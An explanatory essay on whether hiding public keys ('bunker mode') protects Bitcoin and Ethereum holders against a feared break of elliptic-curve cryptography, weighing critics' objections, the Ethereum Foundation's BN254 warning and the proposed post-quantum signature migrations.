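Drake proposed bunker mode against one threat, a method for computing private keys from public ones, and not to prevent phishing or secure an exchange's computers, so the thefts of 2026 don't refute it. They happened while signatures were secure and are little evidence of what thieves would do if signatures failed. If the curve were broken, an owner who never falls for a scam could still lose coins if their public key was exposed.

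The comparison does matter when people decide what to do first.

| Case | Reported loss | What might have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Keystone data leak | None reported | Deleting old orders on time; ignoring unexpected calls about the wallet |
| Tampered Ledger devices | About $86 million | Tighter control of resellers |
| Coldcard thefts | $88.6 million in early counts, later more than $130 million | A properly random seed phrase |
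| Binance theft | $6.34 billion | Smaller hot wallets; stricter controls on signing |

The three thefts total roughly $6.6 billion, nearly all of it from Binance. No publicly known theft has come from breaking secp256k1, so anyone who set priorities from the known thefts alone would spend nothing on hidden keys.

But a break could cost far more than the three thefts. The 6.26 million bitcoin behind exposed keys were worth about $280 billion at early December's prices. A 2.4% chance of losing them all within a year would be an expected loss as large as the three thefts combined. This calculation exaggerates what a thief could gain, since nobody could sell that many coins at the existing price, and no one outside the laboratories can say whether 2.4% is too high or too low. Still, it shows why an exchange with billions in reserve might sensibly pay for protection against a break, even though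 one has never happened.

Most individuals, such as someone with $5,000 in a hardware wallet, gain more from checking whether their device generated a weak seed phrase, and from refusing to discuss the phrase with callers, than from hiding a public key. People have limited time and attention for security, and a warning about elliptic curves may lead them to use both on the less likely danger.

Exchanges have a similar problem. The Binance attackers targeted the engineers who would carry out a migration. The more often these engineers prepare transfers and open cold storage, the more chances they have to approve something on a compromised machine. A single well-planned move of reserves adds little of this risk, but changing addresses as a permanent routine adds more.

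False reassurance is perhaps the most serious of these problems for people who hold their own keys. The name "bunker mode" suggests protection from every kind of theft, but a thief can have the seed phrase for an address that is on no list of exposed keys, and the blockchain shows no sign of this until the coins leave. Owners would do better to make sure the seed phrase is safe before they think about the public key. A new address from a stolen phrase doesn't protect the coins, so anyone whose phrase is stolen needs a new wallet with a new phrase. If that wallet uses hashed addresses, it also hides its public keys from the start.

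## Would hidden coins keep their value if other systems broke?

Hiding a key can stop a thief from taking someone's coins, but it can't protect the coins' price or keep the network running. Three critics made versions of this point in October. Haseeb Qureshi thought that if stolen coins flooded the market, careful holders would have nothing worth selling. Eli Ben-Sasson pointed to the other parts of Ethereum that rely on elliptic curves, and Taylor Monahan, a security researcher who founded the wallet company MyCrypto, pointed to the rest of the internet.

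They would largely be right about a break that was sudden, total and public from the first day. Events in December have been different so far. The Ethereum Foundation declared one curve insecure while ordinary wallets kept working, although bitcoin had already lost an eighth of its price in a day.

### A market full of stolen coins

Qureshi wrote that protected coins are "worthless if all of the other coins are being hacked and mass-sold". Buyers pay the same price for a bitcoin whether or not its owner's key was hidden. If thieves sold in bulk, careful owners would lose money too, and buyers who decided that nobody could safely own bitcoin might never come back.

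"All of the other coins" is an overstatement for Bitcoin, since up to 69% of the supply is behind hidden keys. But thieves could do great damage with much less than the remaining 31%, because only a small part of the supply changes hands on a typical day. "Worthless" is also an overstatement, unless the price falls to zero and stays there. After a 90% fall, someone who still has their coins has a tenth of their savings and some chance of a recovery, while someone whose coins are gone has neither.

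Thieves who want money have a reason to avoid a crash, because selling a million stolen bitcoin at once would destroy much of the coins' value. Project Eleven's *quantum attack vectors in ethereum* predicts "quiet, selective" thefts that would look like regular transactions or ordinary hacks. The company, which sells protection against quantum computers, was writing about quantum attacks, but a thief with a mathematical shortcut would have the same incentive. The price might then hold up for months, and hidden coins would stay safe and keep their value.

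Not every attacker would be so patient. A hostile government might want to cause damage, and a trader who had bet on a fall in prices could profit from causing one. A thief who suspected that someone else had the same method would also want to reach the richest addresses first, rather than take coins slowly.

### The curves that run Ethereum

Ben-Sasson's objection doesn't depend on panic selling, because Ethereum could stop working properly even if nobody stole from a wallet. Its computers use elliptic curves for more than payments.

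One use is voting. Validators, the computers of people who stake ether, vote on which blocks to accept and sign their votes with keys on the curve BLS12-381. Pairings on this curve let software merge thousands of signatures into one short signature that other computers can check quickly. Without merging, the votes of hundreds of thousands of validators would take up far too much space.

Someone who could forge these signatures could vote in other people's names. Ethereum treats a block as final once validators with two thirds of the staked ether have voted for it. An attacker with more than a third of the votes could stop blocks from becoming final, and one with two thirds could finalise a version of the ledger that left out recent payments. Neither attacker could spend the ether in someone's wallet, because every computer still checks the owner's ECDSA signature. But an owner with a hidden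 key might be unable to spend the money until people agreed on which version of the ledger to use.

Ben-Sasson's other example was KZG commitments, named after their three inventors. Many people use Ethereum through rollups, cheaper networks that process transactions separately and publish the data on Ethereum in batches. A KZG commitment is a 48-byte value that represents a batch of about 128 kilobytes. With a short proof, a computer can use it to check that a piece of data belongs to the batch without downloading the whole batch.

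These commitments also use BLS12-381, along with a set of public values from a 2023 ceremony with more than 140,000 contributions. The values depend on a secret number that nobody can know as long as at least one contributor destroyed their part. An attacker who broke the curve could find that number and produce convincing proofs for false data. Rollups would be affected first, because Ethereum records ordinary wallet balances with hashes instead.

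Ben-Sasson also expected fees to soar. That seems likely in an emergency, since people trying to leave would compete for block space, and if rollups stopped working, some of their users would move to the main network. Emptying an Ethereum account with three tokens cost about 9 cents in early December, when fees were low. If fees rose a thousandfold, it would cost about $90, more than many small accounts contain.

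This part of the objection looks stronger now than it did in October. On 6 December Buterin wrote that BLS12-381 was "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe", according to Halvorsen (2026) in *Buterin*. He cited unverified "whisper networks", so the claim rests on rumour, though he is well placed to hear reliable rumours. He also said that Ethereum's developers had reworked their plans towards hash-based cryptography. Maldonado (2026), in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum*, reports that the developers have sped up work on a post-quantum voting system but have set no date for it.

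Bitcoin has much less of this problem. Its miners compete to add blocks by computing hashes, so breaking the elliptic curve would not let anyone forge their work. A bitcoin holder with a hidden key would still worry about the price, but could expect new blocks to keep arriving.

### If the rest of the internet broke too

Monahan, like Lindell, argued that a general break would ruin far more than crypto. If people could no longer trust bank websites or software updates, someone with hidden coins might struggle to find a working exchange and have more urgent worries.

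Fake software updates could also put the hidden coins themselves in danger. Makers of wallet apps and hardware wallets usually sign their updates digitally. If a thief could forge a maker's signature, a fake update could copy the seed phrase even from a wallet that had never exposed a public key.

But banks would recover more easily than blockchains. A bank can freeze accounts, reverse payments and ask customers to visit a branch with a passport. A company that runs its own systems can also replace their cryptography without asking thousands of independent operators to agree. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their migrations by mid-2027, a year before Ethereum's target for its upgrades. So even if other systems broke too, crypto could still be in trouble after much of the internet had recovered.

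### Breaks that are partial or gradual

All three objections assume that most systems would fail together. In March, Babbush and colleagues, including Drake, similarly called the expected arrival of powerful quantum computers "a singular discontinuity in the history of digital security". But they also distinguished between fast and slow machines, which suggests a less abrupt change, because slow machines could attack only some coins.

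A mathematical attack could be even more uneven, working on some curves and not others, or costing so much that only a few targets were worth attacking. A network might also halt and later restore ownership, roughly as Ethereum did after a large theft in 2016. The value of a hidden key varies greatly between these cases.

| What happens | What a hidden key is worth |
|---|---|
| Everything breaks at once, in public | Little, because the owner may find no buyers |
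| Only special curves fail, such as BN254 | Nothing yet, because thieves still can't attack wallet keys |
| secp256k1 breaks, but each key is expensive to recover | A great deal, because thieves take exposed coins and the market may survive |
| secp256k1 breaks cheaply, but the attacker keeps it secret | A great deal until the owner spends or the secret gets out |
| secp256k1 breaks, and the network halts and restores ownership | It depends on the rules, but a key no thief has seen may help to prove ownership |

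Drake's October scenario of a week per key belongs in the third row. The critics mostly had the first row in mind, which explains much of their disagreement with him.

Their argument can still change what an owner should do. Suppose an owner sees a 1% chance of a break that would empty their exposed address, and a 0.5% chance of losing everything through a mistake while moving the coins. If hidden coins kept their full value after a break, moving would be worthwhile. Now suppose that four in five breaks would make even hidden coins worthless and the fifth would halve their price. Hidden coins would then keep, on average, a tenth of their present value after a break, so moving would save an expected 0.1% of the holding, less than the 0.5% at risk from a mistake.

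Going by these invented numbers, the critics' argument matters most for people who might make mistakes. An exchange whose trained staff had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the coins should still move them.

### What the BN254 warning covered

The Ethereum Foundation's warning of 6 December is the closest thing so far to a real test. In it, foundation researchers Drake and Antonio Sanso called BN254 insecure even "against classical, non-quantum attackers", as quoted by Stone, but said that ordinary wallets "need no action".

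Tornado Cash uses the BN254 curve for zero-knowledge proofs, not for signing payments. These proofs let people show that something is true without revealing the details. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, in a shared pool and keeps a secret called a note. To withdraw, the user submits a proof that they know the note for one of the deposits, without revealing which one. A smart contract checks the proof using BN254 and pays the ether to an address the user chooses.

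The contract does not require a signature from the wallet that made the deposit, so someone who could forge a proof could take other people's ether from the pool, however well the owners had hidden their keys. According to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026), Drake said that a single forged proof could drain Tornado Cash and that well-resourced attackers could do this.

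The theft might also go unnoticed for some time. Tornado Cash hides the link between deposits and withdrawals, so a forged withdrawal would look much like a genuine one. Depositors might find out only when the pool ran out of coins before they had all been paid. CoinLab found no report of an actual attack, but this is less reassuring for Tornado Cash than for a wallet whose owner can see the balance.

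CoinLab, citing Abrams, reports that Tornado Cash's four main pools hold about 306,483 ether, or $444 million, and that RAILGUN, another privacy tool, holds about $100 million. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so its users can protect themselves only by withdrawing. Some other applications allow a vote to replace the code that checks their proofs.

Drake and Sanso told users to withdraw calmly over the coming weeks, and about 5,150 ether left the pools in the first three hours. At that rate they would be empty in a little over a week. The researchers also recommended withdrawing to a fresh address, which fits bunker mode but protects the ether only once it has left the pool.

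The reassurance about ordinary wallets doesn't cover every holding, because the warning also included some rollups and bridges. A bridge locks coins on one network and issues matching tokens on another, so the tokens have value only while the coins stay locked. If the bridge relies on BN254 proofs, a forger might be able to take those coins. People holding the matching tokens would then lose money even if they had never exposed a key. Checking their own address wouldn't reveal this risk, so they would need to find out how the bridge works.

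The statement that Ethereum's main network was safe also applied only to BN254. Buterin expressed his doubts about BLS12-381 the same day. The two statements are compatible, but readers could easily have taken the foundation's warning to mean that every other curve was safe.

The estimated security of BN254 had been falling for years. Zellic's *BN254 security level*, from an audit by the security company, explains that an improved attack on such curves had reduced the estimate from 128 bits to around 102. The privacy coin Zcash moved to BLS12-381 for this reason in 2018, but Tornado Cash launched on BN254 the following year. Ethereum had built-in support for BN254 but did not add it for BLS12-381 until 2025.

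The older improvement exploited the pairings that make BN254 useful for proofs, so it does not threaten secp256k1. Outsiders can't tell whether the danger behind December's warning is limited in the same way, because nobody has published an attack.

The episode supports the idea that curves can fail one at a time, with some warning. But it is an easy test, because Tornado Cash's pools hold only about a quarter of 1% of all ether, and depositors can withdraw to wallets that still work. If secp256k1 failed, far more money would be at risk, and ordinary owners would have no safer wallet signature ready to use.

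### Bitcoin's fall on 4 December

Bitcoin fell 12.6% in a day to about $51,750 on 4 December, although nobody had shown that any coins were stolen by breaking signatures. Coins behind hidden keys lost as much value as exposed ones. With about 20 million bitcoin in existence, the fall cut their market value by some $150 billion, more than 20 times what thieves took from Binance in October.

The fall illustrated Qureshi's argument on a small scale, and fear alone was enough to cause it. The NSA had published its notice two days earlier, and on 3 December Drake said that AI had found a better attack on elliptic curves. Halvorsen reports that nine Bitcoin developers said the same day that they knew of no concrete attack and had no inside information. Their statement did not prevent the fall. The laboratories' joint statement and the BN254 warning both came later, so neither can have caused it.

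Other pressures may have contributed to the fall. Some traders could have taken the early miner's transfer that week as preparation for a sale. Traders who borrow to buy bitcoin may also have to sell when the price drops, which can turn a moderate fall into a steep one. The timing makes the news about cryptography a likely cause, but we can't tell from it how much each factor contributed.

The fall wasn't extraordinary for bitcoin either. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the price dropped by nearly 40% in a day and recovered within about two months. This time it kept falling at first. CoinLab's price display later showed bitcoin at about $46,700 after an 8.4% rise in 24 hours, so it had been near $43,000 the day before. Even so, it had kept about three quarters of its value from the start of the month.

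Anyone who had to sell that week took the loss, whatever kind of address they used. Hiding a key doesn't stop the price from falling, so owners who want protection from such falls would have to own less bitcoin.

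## What do critics propose instead?

Haseeb Qureshi, who argued that hidden coins would be worthless in a crash, wants owners to attach a backup signature to their accounts before anyone breaks the ordinary one, a plan he calls "Cryptographic Recovery Mode". Bitcoin and Ethereum developers are also working on new signatures. Either approach could protect coins while their owners spend them, which bunker mode can't do against a fast attack. But neither was ready in early December 2026.

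Qureshi at first described Drake's warning as "a very sober call". A day later he complained of "cryptographic doomerism", the belief that disaster is more or less inevitable. His position had changed less than these quotes suggest. His proposal for a recovery system implies that he still accepted that ECDSA might break and that it was worth preparing. He rejected the idea that owners could save themselves by moving their coins while the network had no replacement for ECDSA ready.

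### Registering a backup key

An owner would have to register while ordinary signatures still work. The wallet creates a second pair of keys for a hash-based signature scheme, and the owner links the new public key to the existing address. The account then works as before unless ECDSA fails. If it does, validators begin to enforce recovery, and a registered address can send funds only with the backup signature. A thief who has computed the ordinary private key can't use it, and the owner keeps the same address, with its tokens and history.

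Validators couldn't introduce this alone. Ethereum's software teams would have to write and test the new rule in advance, and exchanges and other users who run the software would have to adopt it too. Bitcoin has no validators, so its miners and node operators (people whose computers check the blocks) would have to agree.

Owners who never register are the hardest problem. If the network keeps accepting their ECDSA signatures, thieves can take their coins and sell them, causing the crash Qureshi warned about. If it rejects those signatures, the price is safer, but people who were ill, in prison or not following the news lose access to their money. Restoring their access later would require some other proof of ownership.

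Someone would also have to decide that ECDSA had failed. After October's theft from Binance, the exchange took five days to publish its explanation, which had nothing to do with broken signatures. If validators had switched to recovery on the first night, they would have needlessly disrupted every unregistered account. Waiting for proof could do as much harm if the thieves avoided notice.

Registration may also conflict with bunker mode. The obvious way to link a backup key is to sign a statement with the ordinary key, but on Ethereum that signature exposes the public key. A fresh address registered this way would lose its protection against a slow attack. A network could avoid this by recording only a hash of the signed statement until the owner needs it, or by letting people open new accounts with a backup key built in.

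### How a hash-based signature works

The simplest hash-based signature, which Leslie Lamport published in 1979, works by revealing secrets. Suppose a message is only two bits long, so that it can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. The wallet picks four random secrets:

| | Secret for 0 | Secret for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | A | B |
| Second bit | C | D |

It publishes the hashes of all four as the public key. To sign 01, it reveals A and D, which anyone can hash and compare with the published list. A forger who wants to change the message to 11 needs B, and can get it only by reversing a hash.

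The key can safely sign only one message. If the wallet later signs the message 10 with the same key, it also reveals B and C, and anyone can then sign any message.

A real wallet signs a 256-bit fingerprint of the transaction, so it needs 512 secrets. The signature reveals 256 of them, which take up 8,192 bytes at 32 bytes each. Later designs made signatures smaller and combined many one-time keys under a single public key, but some of them require the wallet to keep a record of which keys it has used. A wallet restored from an old backup could have an outdated record and use a key twice.

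*BIP 360* (Beast, Heilman and Duke, 2024), a draft upgrade for Bitcoin, warns that even common habits could leak a one-time key. For example, raising the fee on a stuck payment could leak the key because the wallet signs a second version of the same transaction. People would do this often in an emergency, when they were competing for space in the next block.

SPHINCS+ lets a wallet sign many times without keeping such a record. Its signatures are more than 7,800 bytes each, compared with 64 today, according to Spark's *BIP-360 (Pay-to-Quantum-Resistant-Hash)*. In its newer formats, Bitcoin counts signature data at a quarter of its size, so a simple payment with one of these signatures would still use about 2,000 bytes of a block's allowance. A block would hold roughly 500 such payments, instead of about 5,000 simple payments of the older kind. Ten million payments with SPHINCS+ signatures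 would fill every block for nearly five months.

These drawbacks matter less for a backup than for everyday payments. Until an emergency, Qureshi's scheme would need to store only a short hash for each account, and an owner might use the backup key just once. The wallet could also generate the backup key from the existing seed phrase, so the owner wouldn't need to make another backup, but anyone who stole the phrase would have both keys.

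### Hashes or lattices

Lattice signatures are much smaller. Spark puts signatures from FALCON-512, a lattice scheme, at about 666 bytes, less than a tenth the size of SPHINCS+ signatures. Buterin still prefers hashes because he fears AI-driven mathematics will weaken lattices too. A network that replaced elliptic curves with lattices might soon have to migrate again.

Drake has the same worry about all "algebraic" cryptography, in which he includes elliptic curves and lattices. On 2 December EconoTimes relayed an unverified account of Anthropic research into one family of lattice schemes. According to the account, the computation needed for an attack grows much more slowly with key size than experts had assumed, so longer keys would add less protection than expected. The attack is not practical, and EconoTimes had reported the day before that attacks in Anthropic's recent work would need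 a quantum computer. But Drake pointed out that cryptographers tend to make such attacks more efficient over time. He thought some lattice schemes might not have passed NIST's selection if the result had come out earlier.

This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the approved lattice standards are unsafe. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings don't affect those standards, and July's attack on HAWK does not work on other lattice schemes.

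Hash functions can also be broken, and AI has already made small advances in attacking two of them. *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) reports that the foundation's researchers have settled on a single hash function that Ethereum already uses. This is presumably Keccak, since EconoTimes describes the planned signatures as Keccak-based. Cryptographers have studied Keccak for longer than newer functions such as Poseidon, which suits zero-knowledge proofs better. Relying on one function lets experts concentrate on testing it, but a serious flaw would then affect the whole network. Such a flaw could also undermine bunker mode, because Ethereum addresses use Keccak to hide public keys.

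### Bitcoin's draft

BIP-360 would give Bitcoin a new address format called Pay-to-Merkle-Root, whose addresses start with bc1z. It keeps most of Taproot's features but removes the public key that Taproot puts on the blockchain. The address contains a hash that commits to a set of possible spending conditions, and the owner reveals only the condition they use. Beast and colleagues wrote it mainly to protect against quantum computers, but they also intend it to resist future mathematical attacks on elliptic curves.

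On its own, BIP-360 gives an owner little more protection than the hashed addresses Bitcoin already has. Owners would still sign with secp256k1 and expose their keys when they spend. Beast and colleagues acknowledge this and claim protection only against "long exposure" attacks, which Babbush and colleagues call at-rest attacks. Anyone who rejects bunker mode because it fails during a spend should reject BIP-360 in its present form for the same reason.

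The format is useful because developers could later add new signatures to it more easily than to the older hashed formats. Earlier versions of the draft included post-quantum signatures. An October 2024 revision replaced XMSS, a hash-based scheme, with a lattice scheme, citing size and NIST's approval. Buterin's warning makes that choice look less safe now. The current version includes neither scheme and raises the possibility of adding more than one new scheme, in case one fails.

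The programming seems manageable. *BIP 360 (P2MR) implemented in Bitcoin Core on regtest* describes a version, built for a private test network, that needed fewer than 100 lines of changes to the rules for checking transactions. But the proposal is still a draft, with no activation date, and Bitcoin Magazine explains that its inclusion in the official collection of proposals doesn't mean developers have endorsed it. Sending coins to a bc1z address is unsafe for now, because anyone can spend coins there until the network enforces the new rules.

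The new signatures are further behind. A Bitcoin developers' working group expects to produce draft proposals by late January 2027, according to Basis Desk's *Crypto capitulation deepens as AI security alarms trigger cryptographic overhaul* (2026). Taproot took effect in November 2021, 22 months after it received its proposal number. At that pace, a signature proposal published in January 2027 would take effect around November 2028. Fear could speed this up, but a dispute over which scheme to use could easily delay it.

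Beast and colleagues don't address what to do with coins that never move. Another draft, BIP-361, would eventually retire the old signatures, but it can't go ahead until Bitcoin has a post-quantum signature. *BIP 360 (Pay-to-Merkle-Root)* notes that it doesn't provide one. Some of BIP-360's contributors have separately proposed a scheme called Hourglass to deal with a sudden flood of stolen coins.

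### Ethereum's shrinking timetable

Ethereum has a more detailed plan and has quickly brought its deadline forward. In September the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) set December 2029 as the target for making the whole main network resistant to quantum computers. The work would take five upgrades after Glamsterdam, the next upgrade due, at an average of 7.2 months each. The foundation called that pace "quite aggressive".

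By 12 November a group called Ethlabs wanted Ethereum to finish its post-quantum pivot in 2027, according to Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026). On 23 November the Ethereum Foundation made defences against quantum computers and AI its highest priority and doubled its protocol security team, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Drake told EconoTimes that the foundation had changed its target date to mid-2028 and might move faster still.

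Under the new plan, EconoTimes reports, hash-based methods would replace ECDSA signatures in wallets and the elliptic curves behind validators' votes and rollup data. The size of the new signatures is a problem for the votes. *Ethereum Launches Post-Quantum Roadmap With 2029 Upgrade Target*, from Particle.news, puts each signature at about 3,000 bytes and a large batch at roughly 30 megabytes. Researchers hope to replace such a batch with a proof of about 125 kilobytes that all the signatures have been checked.

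Mid-2028 looks ambitious. Developers have tentatively scheduled Glamsterdam for 26 January 2027, which leaves about 17 months. Five more upgrades in that time would mean one every three and a half months. EconoTimes reports that developers now want the new cryptography in the second upgrade after Glamsterdam, which would allow about eight months for each. But those two upgrades would then have to include work that the September plan had spread over five.

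To save time, developers have cut other work. On 3 December they agreed to remove a feature called FOCIL from Hegotá, the first upgrade after Glamsterdam. The foundation's September plan had made FOCIL one of Hegotá's two main features. It would let groups of validators require a block to include particular payments, which makes censorship harder. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reports that FOCIL's champions withdrew it and that all six teams behind the software that processes transactions agreed. Developers still had to ratify the decision the following week. The new priority was not the only reason for the removal, because some developers also thought FOCIL too complex or unfinished. FOCIL could have helped an owner whose rescue payment somebody was trying to keep out of a block, and that protection is now delayed.

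Hegotá's other main feature, Frame Transactions, would let each account choose how the network checks its signatures. An owner could switch to a hash-based signature and keep the same address, which would remove one of bunker mode's worst inconveniences on Ethereum. Adding a new key wouldn't protect the account if the old ECDSA key could still control it, so the September plan included a further change to block the old key once an account had switched. Developers had not yet decided what else to include in Hegotá, or whether to release it in March or April 2027 or in June or July.

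### The critics' own tests

The critics objected that bunker mode relies on ordinary people to act and leaves many coins exposed. The alternatives have similar problems, and owners also have to wait for them.

| Plan | What the owner has to do | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Bunker mode | Move the coins now and again after each spend | Available now |
| Cryptographic Recovery Mode | Register a backup key in advance | No date |
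| BIP-360 with a later signature | Move the coins to a new format | No date; signature drafts expected in January 2027 |
| Ethereum's new signatures | Switch the account to a new key | Mid-2028, according to Drake |

Registering once is easier than moving coins after every payment, and wallet apps could prompt people to do it. But many owners would ignore the prompts, as they have ignored the advice not to reuse addresses, and fraudsters would send fake ones. Ethereum plans a similar process for validators, who would register their new keys first and start using them several upgrades later. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry*, by Coratger, Wambsgans and colleagues, including Drake, describes the plan. Validators should be easier to organise than the public, because they already run specialised software and earn money from keeping it up to date.

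Neither bunker mode nor new signatures alone can protect coins whose private keys are lost. The critics' plans would protect those coins only if the network also froze them by no longer accepting old signatures.

Some emergency plans would require less of owners beforehand. Beast and colleagues describe one from Buterin, in which Ethereum would undo a large theft and let owners prove that they know the seed behind their private key. A wallet hashes the seed to produce the key, so a thief who has worked out only the private key can't recover the seed from it. Owners wouldn't have to register, and the plan could cover even exposed keys. But it wouldn't help people who have lost their seed, or early Bitcoin users whose wallets never had one. Beast and colleagues also consider undoing blocks "untenable" for Bitcoin.

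The developer Tadge Dryja has proposed a different rescue for Bitcoin, called Lifeboat. In schemes like this, an owner first publishes a hash that commits to a payment and reveals the public key only after the commitment is safely on the blockchain. A thief who then sees the key is too late to make an earlier commitment. This works well only if the thief doesn't already have the public key, so coins in bunker mode would be easier to rescue than coins at exposed addresses.

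### Bunker mode in the meantime

Drake presents bunker mode as a way to protect coins until new signatures arrive, since he accepts that owners will need those signatures to leave bunker mode safely. Qureshi's plan would therefore follow bunker mode more naturally than replace it. The two compete mainly for developers' attention, and bunker mode needs little because Bitcoin wallets already support it.

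Drake's own estimate suggests the wait could be dangerous. He told EconoTimes that freely downloadable AI models are about nine months behind the laboratories' unreleased ones, and that networks could use this time to migrate. Anthropic reportedly found its elliptic-curve weakness in October, so models able to find it again might be public by about July 2027, a year before Ethereum's target. This is a rough guide, because a model of similar general ability might not find the same attack, and the attack might not work on wallet keys.

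If Hegotá arrives on time, careful Ethereum users may be able to protect their own accounts by about then, though the rest of the network would take longer. Bitcoin users have no comparable date. The existing hashed addresses may be their only protection for two years or more, and the critics have not proposed anything they could use sooner.
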